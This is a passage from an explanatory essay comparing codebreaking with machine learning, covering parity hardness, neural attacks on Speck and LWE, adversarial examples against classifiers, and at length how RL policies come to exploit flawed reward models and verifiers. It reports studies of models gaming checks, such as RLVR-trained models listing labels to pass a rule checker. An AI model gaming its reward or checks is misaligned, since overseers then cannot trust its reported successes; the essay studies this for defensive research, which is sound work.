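With only three positions, an attacker might see these examples:

- 110 has label 1, so s_1 ⊕ s_2 = 1
- 011 has label 1, so s_2 ⊕ s_3 = 1
- 111 has label 0, so s_1 ⊕ s_2 ⊕ s_3 = 0

XORing the first equation with the third cancels s_1 and s_2 and leaves s_3 = 1. The second equation then gives s_2 = 0, and the first gives s_1 = 1. This is Gaussian elimination, the method schoolchildren use for simultaneous equations. Solving for 128 unknown bits requires 128 equations, none of which can be derived from the others. Random examples occasionally produce redundant equations, so the attacker collects a few extra. With 138 examples, the chance that the key is still undetermined is below one in a thousand. The elimination takes about 128^3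 bit operations, or 2.1 million, which a laptop finishes in well under a second.

Now suppose the attacker trains a neural network to predict the labels. A network with one hidden layer of modest width can compute any parity, but a nearly correct key predicts the labels no better than guessing. If the network computes the parity for a set that is wrong in just one position, it is right half the time, because two different parities disagree whenever the string has an odd number of ones in the positions where their sets differ, and that happens for half of all strings.

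Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used this observation to bound how much can be learned from the gradient. The labels are +1 and −1, and h is the secret parity. The vector g(x) lists the slope of the network's output f(x; θ) with respect to each parameter, and G² is an upper limit on the average squared length of g(x). The argument below is for the squared-error loss.

1. The loss is half the average of (f − h)² over all strings, so its gradient is the average of f·g minus the average of h·g.
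2. The average of f·g is the same whatever the secret is. Everything the gradient reveals about the secret is in the average of h·g.
3. For one parameter j, the average of h·g_j measures how far the function g_j overlaps with the secret parity. Different parities agree on half of all strings and disagree on the other half, which makes them perpendicular in the geometric sense. The squared overlaps of g_j with all the parities therefore add up to at most the average of g_j². (This is Bessel's inequality, a relative of Pythagoras's theorem.)
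4. There are 2^128 parities, so the average squared overlap with one of them is at most the average of g_j² divided by 2^128.
5. Adding up the parameters gives

Var ≤ G² / 2^128

Var, the variance of the gradient across the possible secrets, is the average squared distance between the gradient for one secret and the mean gradient for all of them. The typical distance is its square root, at most G × 2^−64, or about 5 × 10^−20 times G. Standard double-precision arithmetic has a relative rounding error of about 10^−16, thousands of times larger. Using random examples adds sampling error, which shrinks only in proportion to 1/√B when averaging over B examples, so detecting a signal of 2^−64 would take something like 2^128 examples.

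The bound holds for any architecture, so a deeper or wider network does not help. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on random parities of various lengths. At around 30 bits, the network did no better than guessing within a reasonable training time. Gaussian elimination would solve the same problem from a few dozen examples.

The difficulty extends to any method that learns about its data only through averages, which theorists call a statistical-query method. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) estimates that finding a hidden parity of d bits takes about 2^d τ² queries, where τ is the error in each average. With 128 bits and an error of one in a million, that is about 2^88 queries. According to *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026), any class of networks rich enough to express every parity contains targets that full-batch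 gradient descent cannot learn in a number of steps polynomial in the input length, even if most of its other targets are easy.

### What the parity result does not rule out

The bound's denominator is the number of candidates, so the signal can be stronger when there are fewer of them. If the attacker knows that the secret set has only three of the 128 positions, there are 341,376 possibilities instead of 2^128. The signal can then be as large as G/584, which is easily detectable with ordinary arithmetic.

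Barak and colleagues tested parities like this, with two to four relevant positions out of ten to thirty. They tried fifteen network configurations, with several loss functions and many batch sizes. For every combination, there was at least one learning rate at which SGD solved the problem perfectly within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the trials. The number of steps grew roughly as n^(ck), where n is the length of the string, k is the number of relevant positions and c is a small constant. The growth became steeper for larger n.

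The error usually stayed near that of guessing for most of the training and then dropped suddenly. A random search sometimes finds the right set early, but in a million trials none of the runs did, which suggests that SGD was not succeeding by luck. Barak and colleagues show that the parameters for the relevant positions grow steadily while the loss barely moves. A developer who watched only the loss could easily conclude that training was nowhere near a solution shortly before it found one.

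None of this makes gradient descent practical when the secret involves many positions. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) cites a conjecture that certain ordinary networks need at least on the order of d^(k−1) steps to learn a parity of k positions out of d. Ignoring constants, that is about 16,000 steps for three positions out of 128 and about 9 × 10^18 for ten.

Gaussian elimination's advantage over gradient descent in this example also depends on the data being exact, or close to it. Gaussian elimination combines many equations, so a single wrong label can spoil the result. If 5 per cent of the labels are wrong, an attacker can still pick 128 examples, solve for the answer, and check it against other examples, repeating until it passes. All 128 labels will be right about once in 700 tries. If 25 per cent are wrong, that falls to about once in 10^16. Barak and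 colleagues note that, for sparse parities with even a little noise, researchers believe every method needs a number of steps that grows about as fast as SGD's.

In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved that SGD on one example at a time can learn anything that any efficient algorithm can learn from examples, including a full-length parity. The bound above doesn't rule this out because it concerns averages over all strings, while a gradient computed from a single example can carry that example into the parameters intact. They design the network's starting parameters so that its updates carry out the steps of whatever algorithm they choose, such as Gaussian elimination.

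Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, extended this to larger batches. The result still holds if bρ is below 1/8, where b is the batch size and ρ is the numerical precision of the gradients. For a batch of 1,000, that requires only about 13 bits of precision. If b is much larger than log(n)/ρ², SGD can do no more than a method that sees only averages.

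These theorems show that gradient descent can sometimes find what a codebreaker finds, but they are much weaker evidence that it will. A person who writes Gaussian elimination into the starting parameters has already supplied the codebreaker's idea. Developers normally start from random parameters, and Abbe and Sandon conjecture that training from a random start fails on targets like the full parity.

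### Neural networks as tools for codebreakers

Cryptographers have also tried neural networks on real ciphers. The best-known result is Aron Gohr's 2019 attack on Speck32/64, a small cipher that the National Security Agency published in 2013. The cipher scrambles a 32-bit block with a 64-bit key by repeating a simple operation for 22 rounds. Cryptanalysts often start with a version that has fewer rounds, to see how many an attack can break.

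Gohr built on differential cryptanalysis, in which the analyst encrypts two messages that differ in a few chosen bits and studies how the ciphertexts differ. He trained a network to tell such pairs of ciphertexts from random pairs. *A Deeper Look at Machine Learning-Based Cryptanalysis*, by Benamira, Gerault and colleagues, reproduces the figures below from his work. They compare the network with a conventional method that looks up the probability of each difference in a table. Random guessing would score 50 per cent.

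| Rounds of Speck | Conventional method | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.1% | 92.9% |
| 6 | 75.8% | 78.8% |
| 7 | 59.1% | 61.6% |
| 8 | 51.2% | 51.4% |

Gohr then used his networks to recover the key of an 11-round version in an estimated 2^38 operations, 256 times fewer than the 2^46 needed for the best earlier attack. Later attacks with neural networks reached 13 of the full 22 rounds.

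Gradient descent found a pattern that the conventional method missed. The network could still tell real pairs from altered ones when both had the same distribution of differences. Benamira and colleagues concluded that it was very probably inferring differences one or two rounds before the end. They then wrote a program without a neural network that matched its accuracy for five to seven rounds and ran faster.

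But Gohr supplied much of the attack himself. He chose the difference between the messages, set the task of telling real pairs from random ones, and designed a separate procedure to turn the network's scores into guesses about the key. The networks for seven and eight rounds also needed more elaborate training. Researchers have since combined neural networks with several other kinds of cryptanalysis. *Enhancing Deep Learning-Based Rotational-XOR Attacks on Lightweight Block Ciphers Simon32/64 and Simeck32/64* (2025) lists linear, integral and rotational-XOR versions, each of which takes its basic idea from an existing method.

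The other main line of work attacks a problem called learning with errors (LWE), which underlies many of the encryption schemes meant to withstand quantum computers. It resembles the noisy parity problem, with arithmetic modulo a larger number q instead of modulo 2. The attacker sees pairs (a, b) with

b = a·s + e mod q

where a is a random list of n numbers, s is the secret list, and e is a small random error. Wenger, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *SALSA*, observed that without the modulus this would be linear regression, an easy job for machine learning. The modulus makes b jump back to zero whenever the sum passes a multiple of q, which destroys the smooth relation between the secret and the data.

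SALSA trains a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict b from a. Once the predictions are somewhat better than chance, a second program uses the transformer to extract the secret. For example, if the entries of s are all 0 or 1, the program can add q/2 to the first number in a. The correct b stays about the same if the first entry of s is 0 and moves by q/2 if it is 1, so the change in the transformer's prediction reveals the entry. A third program checks each guess at the secret by computing b − a·s. With q = 251, the results have a standard deviation of about 3 if the guess is right and about 72 if it is wrong.

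The first version of the attack handled at most 128 dimensions and only secrets with three non-zero entries, all of which an exhaustive search could have found. *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression* (Alfarano, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) describes later improvements. By 2023 the attack could recover secrets with 63 non-zero entries in 512 dimensions, and the paper's own version can recover secrets with 75. Trying every secret with 75 non-zero entries would take about 10^91 attempts. A rival attack without a neural network had recovered secrets with 60 non-zero entries in the same setting.

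Most of this progress came from an extra step before training. Attackers run a lattice-reduction algorithm, a standard tool of human cryptanalysis, which combines the equations so that most of the numbers in *a* become small. The sum then passes multiples of *q* less often, so the network again has a nearly smooth relation to learn. The positions where the numbers stay large are called the cruel region. Earlier versions of the attack failed if the secret had more than three non-zero entries there. *TAPAS* (2025), which published prepared data for such attacks, tested secrets with three or four. Alfarano and colleagues reached eight, partly by showing the network the same examples many times.

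The researchers used about 42 million processor-hours to prepare the data, or about 4,800 years on one processor. Training a model took about five days on one graphics card. They represented each number as a point on a circle, so that 0 and q − 1 are neighbours, and told the network which numbers were in the cruel region. Early in training, the network's outputs tended to drift towards the centre of the circle, where the loss is the same whatever the right answer is. The researchers added a penalty to the loss to prevent this.

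*Benchmarking Attacks on Learning with Errors* (2024) contains another example of human insight. In some structured versions of LWE, an attacker can rotate the data so that the cruel region falls on the part of the secret with the fewest non-zero entries. The network did not discover this symmetry. The attacks still depend on secrets that are mostly zeros, which some designers favour for speed, and cannot break LWE with uniformly random secrets at realistic sizes.

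In both cases gradient descent helped after a person had found a version of the problem in which small changes could improve the score. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deliberately produced the same effect. They gave a network several small pictures, each of a sloping line, and asked whether the number of lines sloping one way was odd or even. When they scored only the final answer, training stopped making progress as they added pictures, even over 20,000 steps. It took only 2,500 steps when they also scored the network on the direction of each line.

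### The same method against a learned classifier

Gradient descent needs much less help to find flaws in a trained neural network. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to alignment researchers, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini shows a photograph of a cat that a classifier labels correctly with 88 per cent confidence. When the photograph is altered too slightly for people to notice, the classifier labels it guacamole with 99 per cent confidence. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example.

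An attacker finds one with the same procedure that trains the network. Training holds the examples fixed and changes the parameters to lower the loss. The attack holds the parameters fixed and changes the picture to raise it:

x becomes x + α ∇_x ℓ(y, f(x; θ))

where x is the list of pixel values, y the correct label and α a small step size. The attacker repeats the step and keeps the total change to each pixel below some limit.

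Tiny changes can have a large effect because there are so many pixels. Suppose that a picture has 100,000 pixel values and that the loss has a slope of 0.01, up or down, in each. Changing every value by 0.01 in the right direction raises the loss by

100,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10

provided the slopes hold steady over that distance. For the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label, a rise of 10 divides that probability by about 22,000. The numbers are invented, but they show how a smooth function of many inputs can have a serious flaw very close to almost any starting point, with a slope leading straight to it. In the parity problem, no such path exists.

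Carlini was surprised at how easy this made his job. He says of neural networks, "If you can train your model, you can attack your model." He cannot run gradient descent on an ordinary compiled program, so people have to find its bugs one at a time.

Even so, researchers have found the attack very hard to defend against. Carlini demonstrates this with a defence that had appeared at a leading computer security conference. The defended classifier got 92 per cent of ordinary pictures right on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. When he ran the inventors' own attack on a sample, accuracy rose to 100 per cent, although an attack should lower it. Carlini reasoned that following the slope in the opposite direction should make the classifier worse. He changed one character in the code to reverse the direction, and accuracy fell to 5 per cent.

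Gradient descent did the searching in that demonstration, but a person noticed that something was wrong and thought of reversing the sign. The inventors had run the same kind of search and concluded that their defence worked. So an easy automatic search doesn't guarantee that the people who run it will learn whether a defence works, although Carlini says he can usually find out in about two days for an image classifier.

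Because one broken defence could be a fluke, Carlini also looks at the best defences, using a standard set of attacks that other researchers introduced in 2020. Their paper seemed to show steady improvement up to that point, and he had hoped for something like 90 per cent accuracy within a few years. About four years later, progress had levelled off well below that. By his count, researchers had written more than 9,000 papers on adversarial examples in ten years, with very limited progress on this problem. He allows that the task may have been too hard, because researchers assumed an attacker who knows everything about the model and can alter any pixel.

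### Which flaws have a slope

Cipher designers try to remove any trace that would help a search of this kind, and the results for Speck show them succeeding. Gohr's network could distinguish real pairs from random ones with 93 per cent accuracy after five rounds, but it did barely better than chance after eight. The full cipher has 22 rounds. Developers of AI systems, by contrast, need an objective that can guide training. If a slightly better answer never scored slightly higher, the model would learn nothing.

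This matters most when the objective is a reward model, since that is itself a neural network. People create adversarial examples for an image classifier by deliberately raising its loss. Training a policy can exploit a reward model's errors without anyone intending it, because each update moves the policy towards answers that the reward model scores more highly, including answers it scores too highly.

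However, the search is usually weaker than an attack on a picture. An answer consists of words, and a word can't be changed by one per cent. Carlini therefore expects text to be harder to attack automatically, and thinks this might make it easier to defend but also harder to check. A policy under RL can also learn only from answers it has produced, whereas someone attacking a picture can change every pixel in whatever direction the gradient indicates.

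Some exploits of a reward model would also be as hard to find as a secret parity. If the model gave its highest score to any answer containing a particular string of thirty random characters, but nothing extra for twenty-nine of them, training would almost certainly never find the string. The score would be flat, as it is in the version of the one-kilobyte program that gives no credit until every digit is right. A preference for long answers does have a slope, because each extra sentence raises the score a little.

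Codebreakers found many flaws like the thirty-character string by reasoning about how a cipher worked. These cases are poor evidence about what gradient descent will find in an AI objective. Carlini's record of broken defences is better evidence, because it concerns learned functions and the same search method. It offers developers little reassurance, since many of those defences came from specialists who knew about the attack and had designed against it.

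## What feedback tells a codebreaker and a learning system

A codebreaker and a policy under RL both learn from their attempts, but they get different kinds of feedback. A wrong guess at the key of a good cipher usually reveals only that it was wrong, while a correct guess reveals exactly what the codebreaker wanted. RL scores every attempt, but an exploit can get the same score as a good answer.

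### What a wrong key reveals

A codebreaker may have only ciphertext, but often has more information, such as a guess at part of the message or the ability to request encryptions, as in the chosen-plaintext game. Either way, the codebreaker can test a candidate key by decrypting some ciphertext with it and looking at the result.

If the cipher is weak, a nearly correct key produces nearly correct text. An analyst who has 19 of the 20 key bytes for a long message under repeated-key XOR can read nineteen letters in every twenty, and the position of the bad letters shows which byte is wrong. The analyst can also find the bytes one at a time, because each affects only every twentieth letter. For each byte, the analyst tries all 256 values and keeps the one that brings the frequencies of those letters closest to those of English. That takes 20 × 256 = 5,120 tries, while a search through whole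 keys could take 2^160.

Designers of modern ciphers remove this help. Flipping one bit of the key changes about half the bits of the output, so a key with 127 of its 128 bits right produces text as meaningless as a random key would. Testing a key shows only whether it is entirely right, so the codebreaker has to look for a partial signal that the designer overlooked. Gohr did this with a shortened version of Speck by using his network's scores to rank guesses about the key.

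A codebreaker who finds the right key knows it, because a wrong key would almost never turn a long ciphertext into readable English. The codebreaker also knows that it was the cipher that failed.

### How a score changes a policy

For a single situation s, the expected reward is

J(θ) = Σ_a π_θ(a | s) r(s, a)

where the sum runs over all possible actions and r(s, a) is the reward for action a. Only the probabilities depend on the parameters θ, and the slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm. The slope of J is therefore an average over the policy's own actions:

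∇J = E_(a∼π_θ) [ r(s, a) ∇ log π_θ(a | s) ]

This is the policy gradient. Training estimates it from a batch of N attempts, usually after subtracting a baseline b, such as the average reward:

∇J ≈ (1/N) Σ_i (r_i − b) ∇ log π_θ(a_i | s_i)

Attempts that beat the baseline become more likely, and the others become less likely.

The formula never uses the slope of the reward with respect to the answer, so the reward can come from a program that returns only pass or fail. RL therefore needs less information than Carlini's attack on image classifiers, which follows a slope from one picture to a worse one. But the sum includes only actions that the policy took. If none of the N attempts is an exploit, the exploit's reward is missing from the update and cannot reinforce the exploit. The exploit's probability may still drift, because it depends on the same parameters as the actions the policy took.

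A rare exploit also gets very little reinforcement on average. Take a simple policy with one adjustable number z_a per action, where the probability of a is proportional to exp(z_a). The expected push on z_a works out as

∂J/∂z_a = π(a) (r(a) − J)

Suppose the average reward is 0.5, and a correct answer and an exploit both earn 1. If the policy gives the correct answer 30 per cent of the time and the exploit one time in a million, the pushes are 0.15 and 0.0000005. Training therefore reinforces the correct answer 300,000 times as strongly, despite the equal rewards.

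### Whether the policy ever tries the exploit

An exploit with a probability of 10^−6 per attempt has a chance of

1 − (1 − 10^−6)^100,000 ≈ 0.095

of appearing at least once in 100,000 attempts. In ten million attempts it is almost certain to appear, and the expected number of appearances is ten. A long enough training run will therefore come across exploits that no tester would see in a sample of a few thousand answers.

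Ten appearances may not be enough for the exploit to spread, though. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small language model on mathematics problems with another language model as the judge. Such judges sometimes mark absurd answers as correct, such as a lone opening bracket or the words "Thought process:". The researchers listed 14 patterns of this kind and measured two things before training, how often the model produced each pattern and how often the judge accepted it. They multiplied the two by the number of answers per training step and called the result the pattern's exposure. With 256 answers a step, a pattern that the model produces 1 per cent of the time and the judge accepts 60 per cent of the time has an exposure of

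256 × 0.01 × 0.6 ≈ 1.5

rewarded exploits per step.

Only 19 of the untouched model's 174,760 answers fell into any of the 14 groups of patterns, and no exploit took hold in the control runs, which produced 76,800 answers each. The researchers therefore added the patterns to the model's earlier training data in controlled doses. A pattern took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs, which include the controls. In all 12, the first to take hold was the one with the highest exposure, while the pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six. Each pattern that took hold had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times beforehand. If that range held more widely, an exploit that turned up ten times in ten million attempts would probably not take hold, but the number of rewards needed surely depends on the model and the size of the training steps.

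Exploits took hold only on hard problems. Lyu and colleagues used GRPO, a common RL method that generates a group of answers to each problem and measures how many standard deviations each answer's score is from the group's average. If the judge accepts one answer out of eight, that answer is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. If it accepts seven, each is only about 0.35 above. An exploit on a problem the model can seldom solve is often the only accepted answer in its group, so training reinforces it strongly.

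Other researchers have also seen rare flaws go unexploited. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes *CHERRL*, a testbed that gives the judge a known bias and records whether the model learns to exploit it. In two settings, the model did not learn to do so within the normal training time. One bias favoured a polite closing tone in instruction-following tasks, the other favoured a rigid format in answers to medical questions, and the model seldom wrote in either way to begin with. The researchers expect that the model might learn to exploit these biases with much longer training.

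An exploit's starting rate doesn't determine when it will take over. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 RL runs on programming problems whose tests had a known loophole, and timed how long it took for half of the model's attempts to be exploits. Models with a higher starting rate sometimes took longer, and the time for the same starting model varied widely when the researchers changed the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of attempts per problem. More attempts per problem made the takeover happen sooner, as the arithmetic above suggests. These results are compatible with Lyu's, because her team kept the training method fixed and studied which of several exploits would take over.

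### How training amplifies a rare exploit

Developers often penalize a policy for moving away from the model they started with. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence

KL(π ‖ π_0) = Σ_a π(a) log(π(a) / π_0(a))

where π_0 is the starting policy. Training then maximizes the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, so a small β means a weak penalty. The best possible policy has a simple form:

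π*(a) ∝ π_0(a) exp(r(a)/β)

The reward multiplies each action's original probability by an exponential factor. For example, the exploit might have an original probability of 10^−6 and receive 0.5 more reward than every other answer.

| β | Multiplier exp(0.5/β) | Exploit's probability at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 148 | 0.015% |
| 0.05 | 22,026 | 2.2% |
| 0.025 | 490 million | 99.8% |

Halving the penalty β from 0.05 to 0.025 takes the policy from using the exploit occasionally to using it almost all the time. The change is abrupt because always using the exploit adds a fixed amount of divergence, log(10^6) ≈ 13.8, and becomes worthwhile once β × 13.8 falls below 0.5, at β ≈ 0.036. Developers who had tested only the version with the stronger penalty would have little warning.

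But the formula describes the best policy, which training may never reach. The reward model described earlier gives its top score to any answer containing a certain string of thirty random characters. If the starting policy picks each character evenly from the 95 on a keyboard, the string has a probability of about 5 × 10^−60. The optimal policy still produces that string almost every time once β is below about 0.0037, but a policy that has to find it by chance would need around 10^59 attempts.

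### When exploits and correct answers score the same

Much recent RL replaces the reward model with an automatic check, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, or runs the model's code against tests, and returns 1 or 0. An exploit that passes the check receives 1, the same as a correct answer, so the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and their relative odds never change.

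Suppose a model solves a problem 10 per cent of the time and produces an accepted exploit 0.1 per cent of the time. Exploits make up about 1 per cent of its accepted answers, and they still do at the optimum. On a harder problem that the model solves only 0.001 per cent of the time, the same exploit makes up 99 per cent of accepted answers both before and after training. But training turns a model that failed this problem nearly every time into one that nearly always passes by cheating.

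Real training does not follow the formula exactly. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested this on a transformer so small that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer. It had to solve 64 single-digit multiplications, and the checker accepted the correct product and one wrong answer for each. The researchers varied how many problems shared a wrong answer. Before training, about 13 per cent of accepted answers were wrong. After training, this fell to 2.5 per cent when each problem had its own wrong answer, but averaged 16 per cent when all 64 shared one. When they gave every problem its own parameters, the sharing made no difference.

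This happens because each problem that accepts a wrong answer pushes that answer's probability up, while each problem that rejects it pushes the probability down. All of these pushes act on the same parameters, so an exploit that works on only one problem is pushed down overall. A codebreaker, by contrast, benefits from a trick that reads one important message even if it fails on every other. The ten runs behind the 16 per cent average ended anywhere from 2 to 56 per cent. Larger training steps made widely shared exploits much more common. Li and colleagues suggest that such differences may explain why some earlier studies found that RL merely preserves a model's exploits and others found that it amplifies them.

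Evidence from large models is less controlled. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models examples of trains and asked for a rule that explained which way they went, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Models trained with RLVR, including GPT-5, often listed the direction of each train instead of giving a rule, which passed a checker that tested only the labels. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and other models without such training did not do this. These models differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLVR. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports a comparison of two more similar models, with exploit rates of 0.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9 per cent for R1-Zero, a version of V3 tuned by RL. It treats this as suggestive, because such rates depend heavily on the task.

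The designers can't tell from the scores which accepted answers are exploits either. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove this for a fixed checker that never rejects a correct answer. Such a checker could accept exactly the same answers in two worlds, one where they are all correct and one where some are exploits. The policy receives the same scores in both, so it changes in the same way and leaves the same training record. No program that reads only that record can distinguish the two worlds, however much data it has, so no correction based only on the record can guarantee fewer exploits without sometimes reducing correct answers.

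Someone who reads an answer and judges it has information that the record lacks. Moya and colleagues show that occasional audits of this kind can supply this information. In their experiments, which included a language model, a correction based on partial audits both reduced exploits and raised correctness.

### Reward models under increasing pressure

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a policy exploits a reward model's errors. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model to compare pairs of answers instead. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those comparisons. They then optimized a policy against a small reward model and tracked the policy's gold score.

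They optimized in two ways. One was RL. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite. The small reward model's score kept rising in both cases, but the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score closely followed

R(d) = d (a − b d) for best-of-n

R(d) = d (a − b log d) for RL

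where a and b are constants that the researchers fitted separately for each method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and has lost all its gains at twice that distance. The RL curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and has lost them all at about 2.7 times that distance. The formula for best-of-n passed a demanding test. The researchers chose it from experiments with n up to 1,000 and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000.

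Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall. If the small reward model's score were the gold score plus independent noise of the same size (both normally distributed), about half of any apparent gain would be real, and the gold score would rise more slowly without ever dropping. Gao and colleagues think the policy moves towards kinds of answer the reward model never saw in training. For instance, a reward model might learn from ordinary examples that longer answers are better, and keep rewarding extra length after it has stopped helping.

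Reward models held up better under optimization when they were larger or trained on more comparisons. A larger policy did not exploit the reward model any more than a smaller one, although the researchers tried only two sizes. They say none of their models was capable enough to manipulate the score on purpose, and warn that their formulas might fail for models that are.

Later work has extended these results more than it has overturned them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the RL formula to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, and found that it predicted how often the trained model's answers won comparisons. The 2022 experiments left the effect of the amount of data unclear. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the best achievable gain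 grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. They derived this from a simplified model and then tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted very well.

It also implies that the gain grows slowly with more data. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40 per cent. The allowed divergence should grow no faster than log M, because beyond that point the policy is mostly exploiting errors. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that approximates the KL-regularized optimum, and have not yet tested this on human preferences or on a policy trained by RL.

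### Sudden changes and extreme scores

Gao's curves are smooth, so a developer could in principle see a decline coming. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found cases without that warning. They trained policies of different sizes on nine flawed rewards in four simulated environments (traffic, a COVID outbreak, insulin for a diabetic patient and an Atari game). With five of the nine rewards, more capable policies scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the true one. With four of those five, the true reward dropped suddenly once the policy reached a certain size.

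In the traffic example, the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. A policy controlled cars that were trying to join a motorway. Small policies merged the cars, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger policies stopped them on the slip road and kept them there. As an invented example, suppose that 20 cars travel at 30 metres a second if nobody merges, and that one merging car slows all 21 to 25. Stopping that car on the slip road instead raises the average speed to about 28.6, but the car never completes its journey.

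The other four flawed rewards did no such harm. In the Atari game, for example, the researchers rewarded a plane for surviving without shooting, and larger policies that did well at this also scored more points in the real game. A flawed score can therefore be harmless throughout the range that training explores. Pan and colleagues saw a large effect of policy size and Gao's team saw none, but Gao's team used pretrained language models, which may already have been large enough to exploit a small reward model.

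A few absurdly high scores could cause a different kind of failure. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether a KL penalty protects against them. They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the error. A quantity is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than every exponential, that is, if

e^(tx) Pr(X > x) → ∞ for every t > 0

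Their theorem applies if the reward under the starting policy is heavy-tailed and has a finite average. For any target average reward and any limit above zero on KL divergence from the starting policy, some policy then reaches the target within the limit. If the true value V is light-tailed, a policy that close to the starting policy is barely any better than it.

An example shows how. Suppose that the chance of a reward above x is 1/x², so that rewards above a million have a probability of 10^−12. A new policy that produces them one time in 100,000 raises its average reward by at least 10. The divergence is only about

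10^−5 × log(10^−5 / 10^−12) ≈ 0.00016

so the penalty hardly notices. If the chance were e^(−x) instead, gaining 10 in this way would cost a divergence of about 10. The penalty works in that case because extreme rewards are so rare to begin with.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if V and X are independent and light-tailed, V has no upper limit and the reward has a continuous distribution, then weakening the penalty makes the optimal policy's true value grow without limit. They doubt that independence holds in practice. In their tests, the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts seemed mostly light-tailed. When they searched deliberately for high-scoring texts, the ones they found had modest rewards and were so improbable that a policy using them even 1 per cent of the time would incur a large penalty.

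A pass-or-fail check can't return an extreme score, so this failure can't happen there. Even with heavy tails, the theorem proves that a bad policy exists but not that training will find it. The researchers think training would more likely end up somewhere else.

### What designers can do with the score

Cipher designers have to publish or deploy a cipher and then cannot control how attackers try to break it, whereas developers of an AI system choose the score, see the system's attempts and can stop training at any time.

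Developers can look for flaws before training begins. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing a checker, which means feeding it large numbers of varied inputs to find wrong answers that it accepts. Developers can also repair flaws they notice during training. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for AI agents, reports that an agent learned to fill its answers with complicated code, which confused the language model that judged them. An extra check on style stopped this.

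A patch may also just lead the policy to a different exploit. Lyu's team repeated four of their runs with a rule that rejected one of the patterns, and in all four the policy exploited another. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a better judge reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it. The weak judge agreed with a panel of reference models 76 to 82 per cent of the time and the strong judge 92 per cent, but throughout training the strong judge still rewarded some improvements that the panel rejected.

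A score is hackable if some change of policy raises it while lowering the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates two theorems by Skalse and colleagues. If the available policies include every small variation on some policy, any unhackable score either ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same value. With a finite set of policies, there is generally a useful score that differs from the true reward and still can't be hacked. Cryptographers ask a cipher to withstand every efficient attack, and the first theorem suggests that a similar demand on an AI score is usually hopeless. But designers need much less, because the score only has to be sound for the policies that training will actually reach.

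Regularization and early stopping keep training within that range. The evidence on KL penalties is mixed. In Gao's experiments, a penalty did no better than early stopping, because the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy was the same with or without it. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) found that KL-penalized training stayed stable in a setting where a method without a reference model sometimes exploited the reward model severely. With or without a penalty, someone has to decide when to stop. Gao's team could see the gold score fall, but ordinary developers have no gold score and need fresh human judgements to notice the same decline. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends collecting them.

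Fresh judgements also allow developers to retrain the reward model on the answers that the current policy is giving. If they split the same total distance d into k rounds and retrain before each one, Gao's formula becomes

R(d) = d (a − b log d + b log k)

At the distance where the gain from a single round would peak, four rounds would more than double it. This assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. The researchers did not test either assumption in this setting, and they expect the formula to fail if the rounds become too short. Still, retraining gives developers an advantage that the designer of a broken cipher lacks, because the new reward model can correct errors before the policy has learned to exploit them much.

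A pretrained model's starting point also protects developers. The model has learned from ordinary text what an answer to a mathematics problem looks like, so it seldom offers a lone bracket. In the KL-regularized formula, the exploit has a small π_0, which the reward has to overcome. In Lyu's control runs, this low starting probability prevented exploitation altogether. But it protects only against exploits that look strange in ordinary text. Confident false answers are common there, and so is code that handles the obvious cases and fails on the rest. The protection is also easy to lose. Lyu's team cites earlier work in which RL brought cheating back even though examples of it made up only about 1 per cent of the fine-tuning data.

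## What trained models can now do as codebreakers

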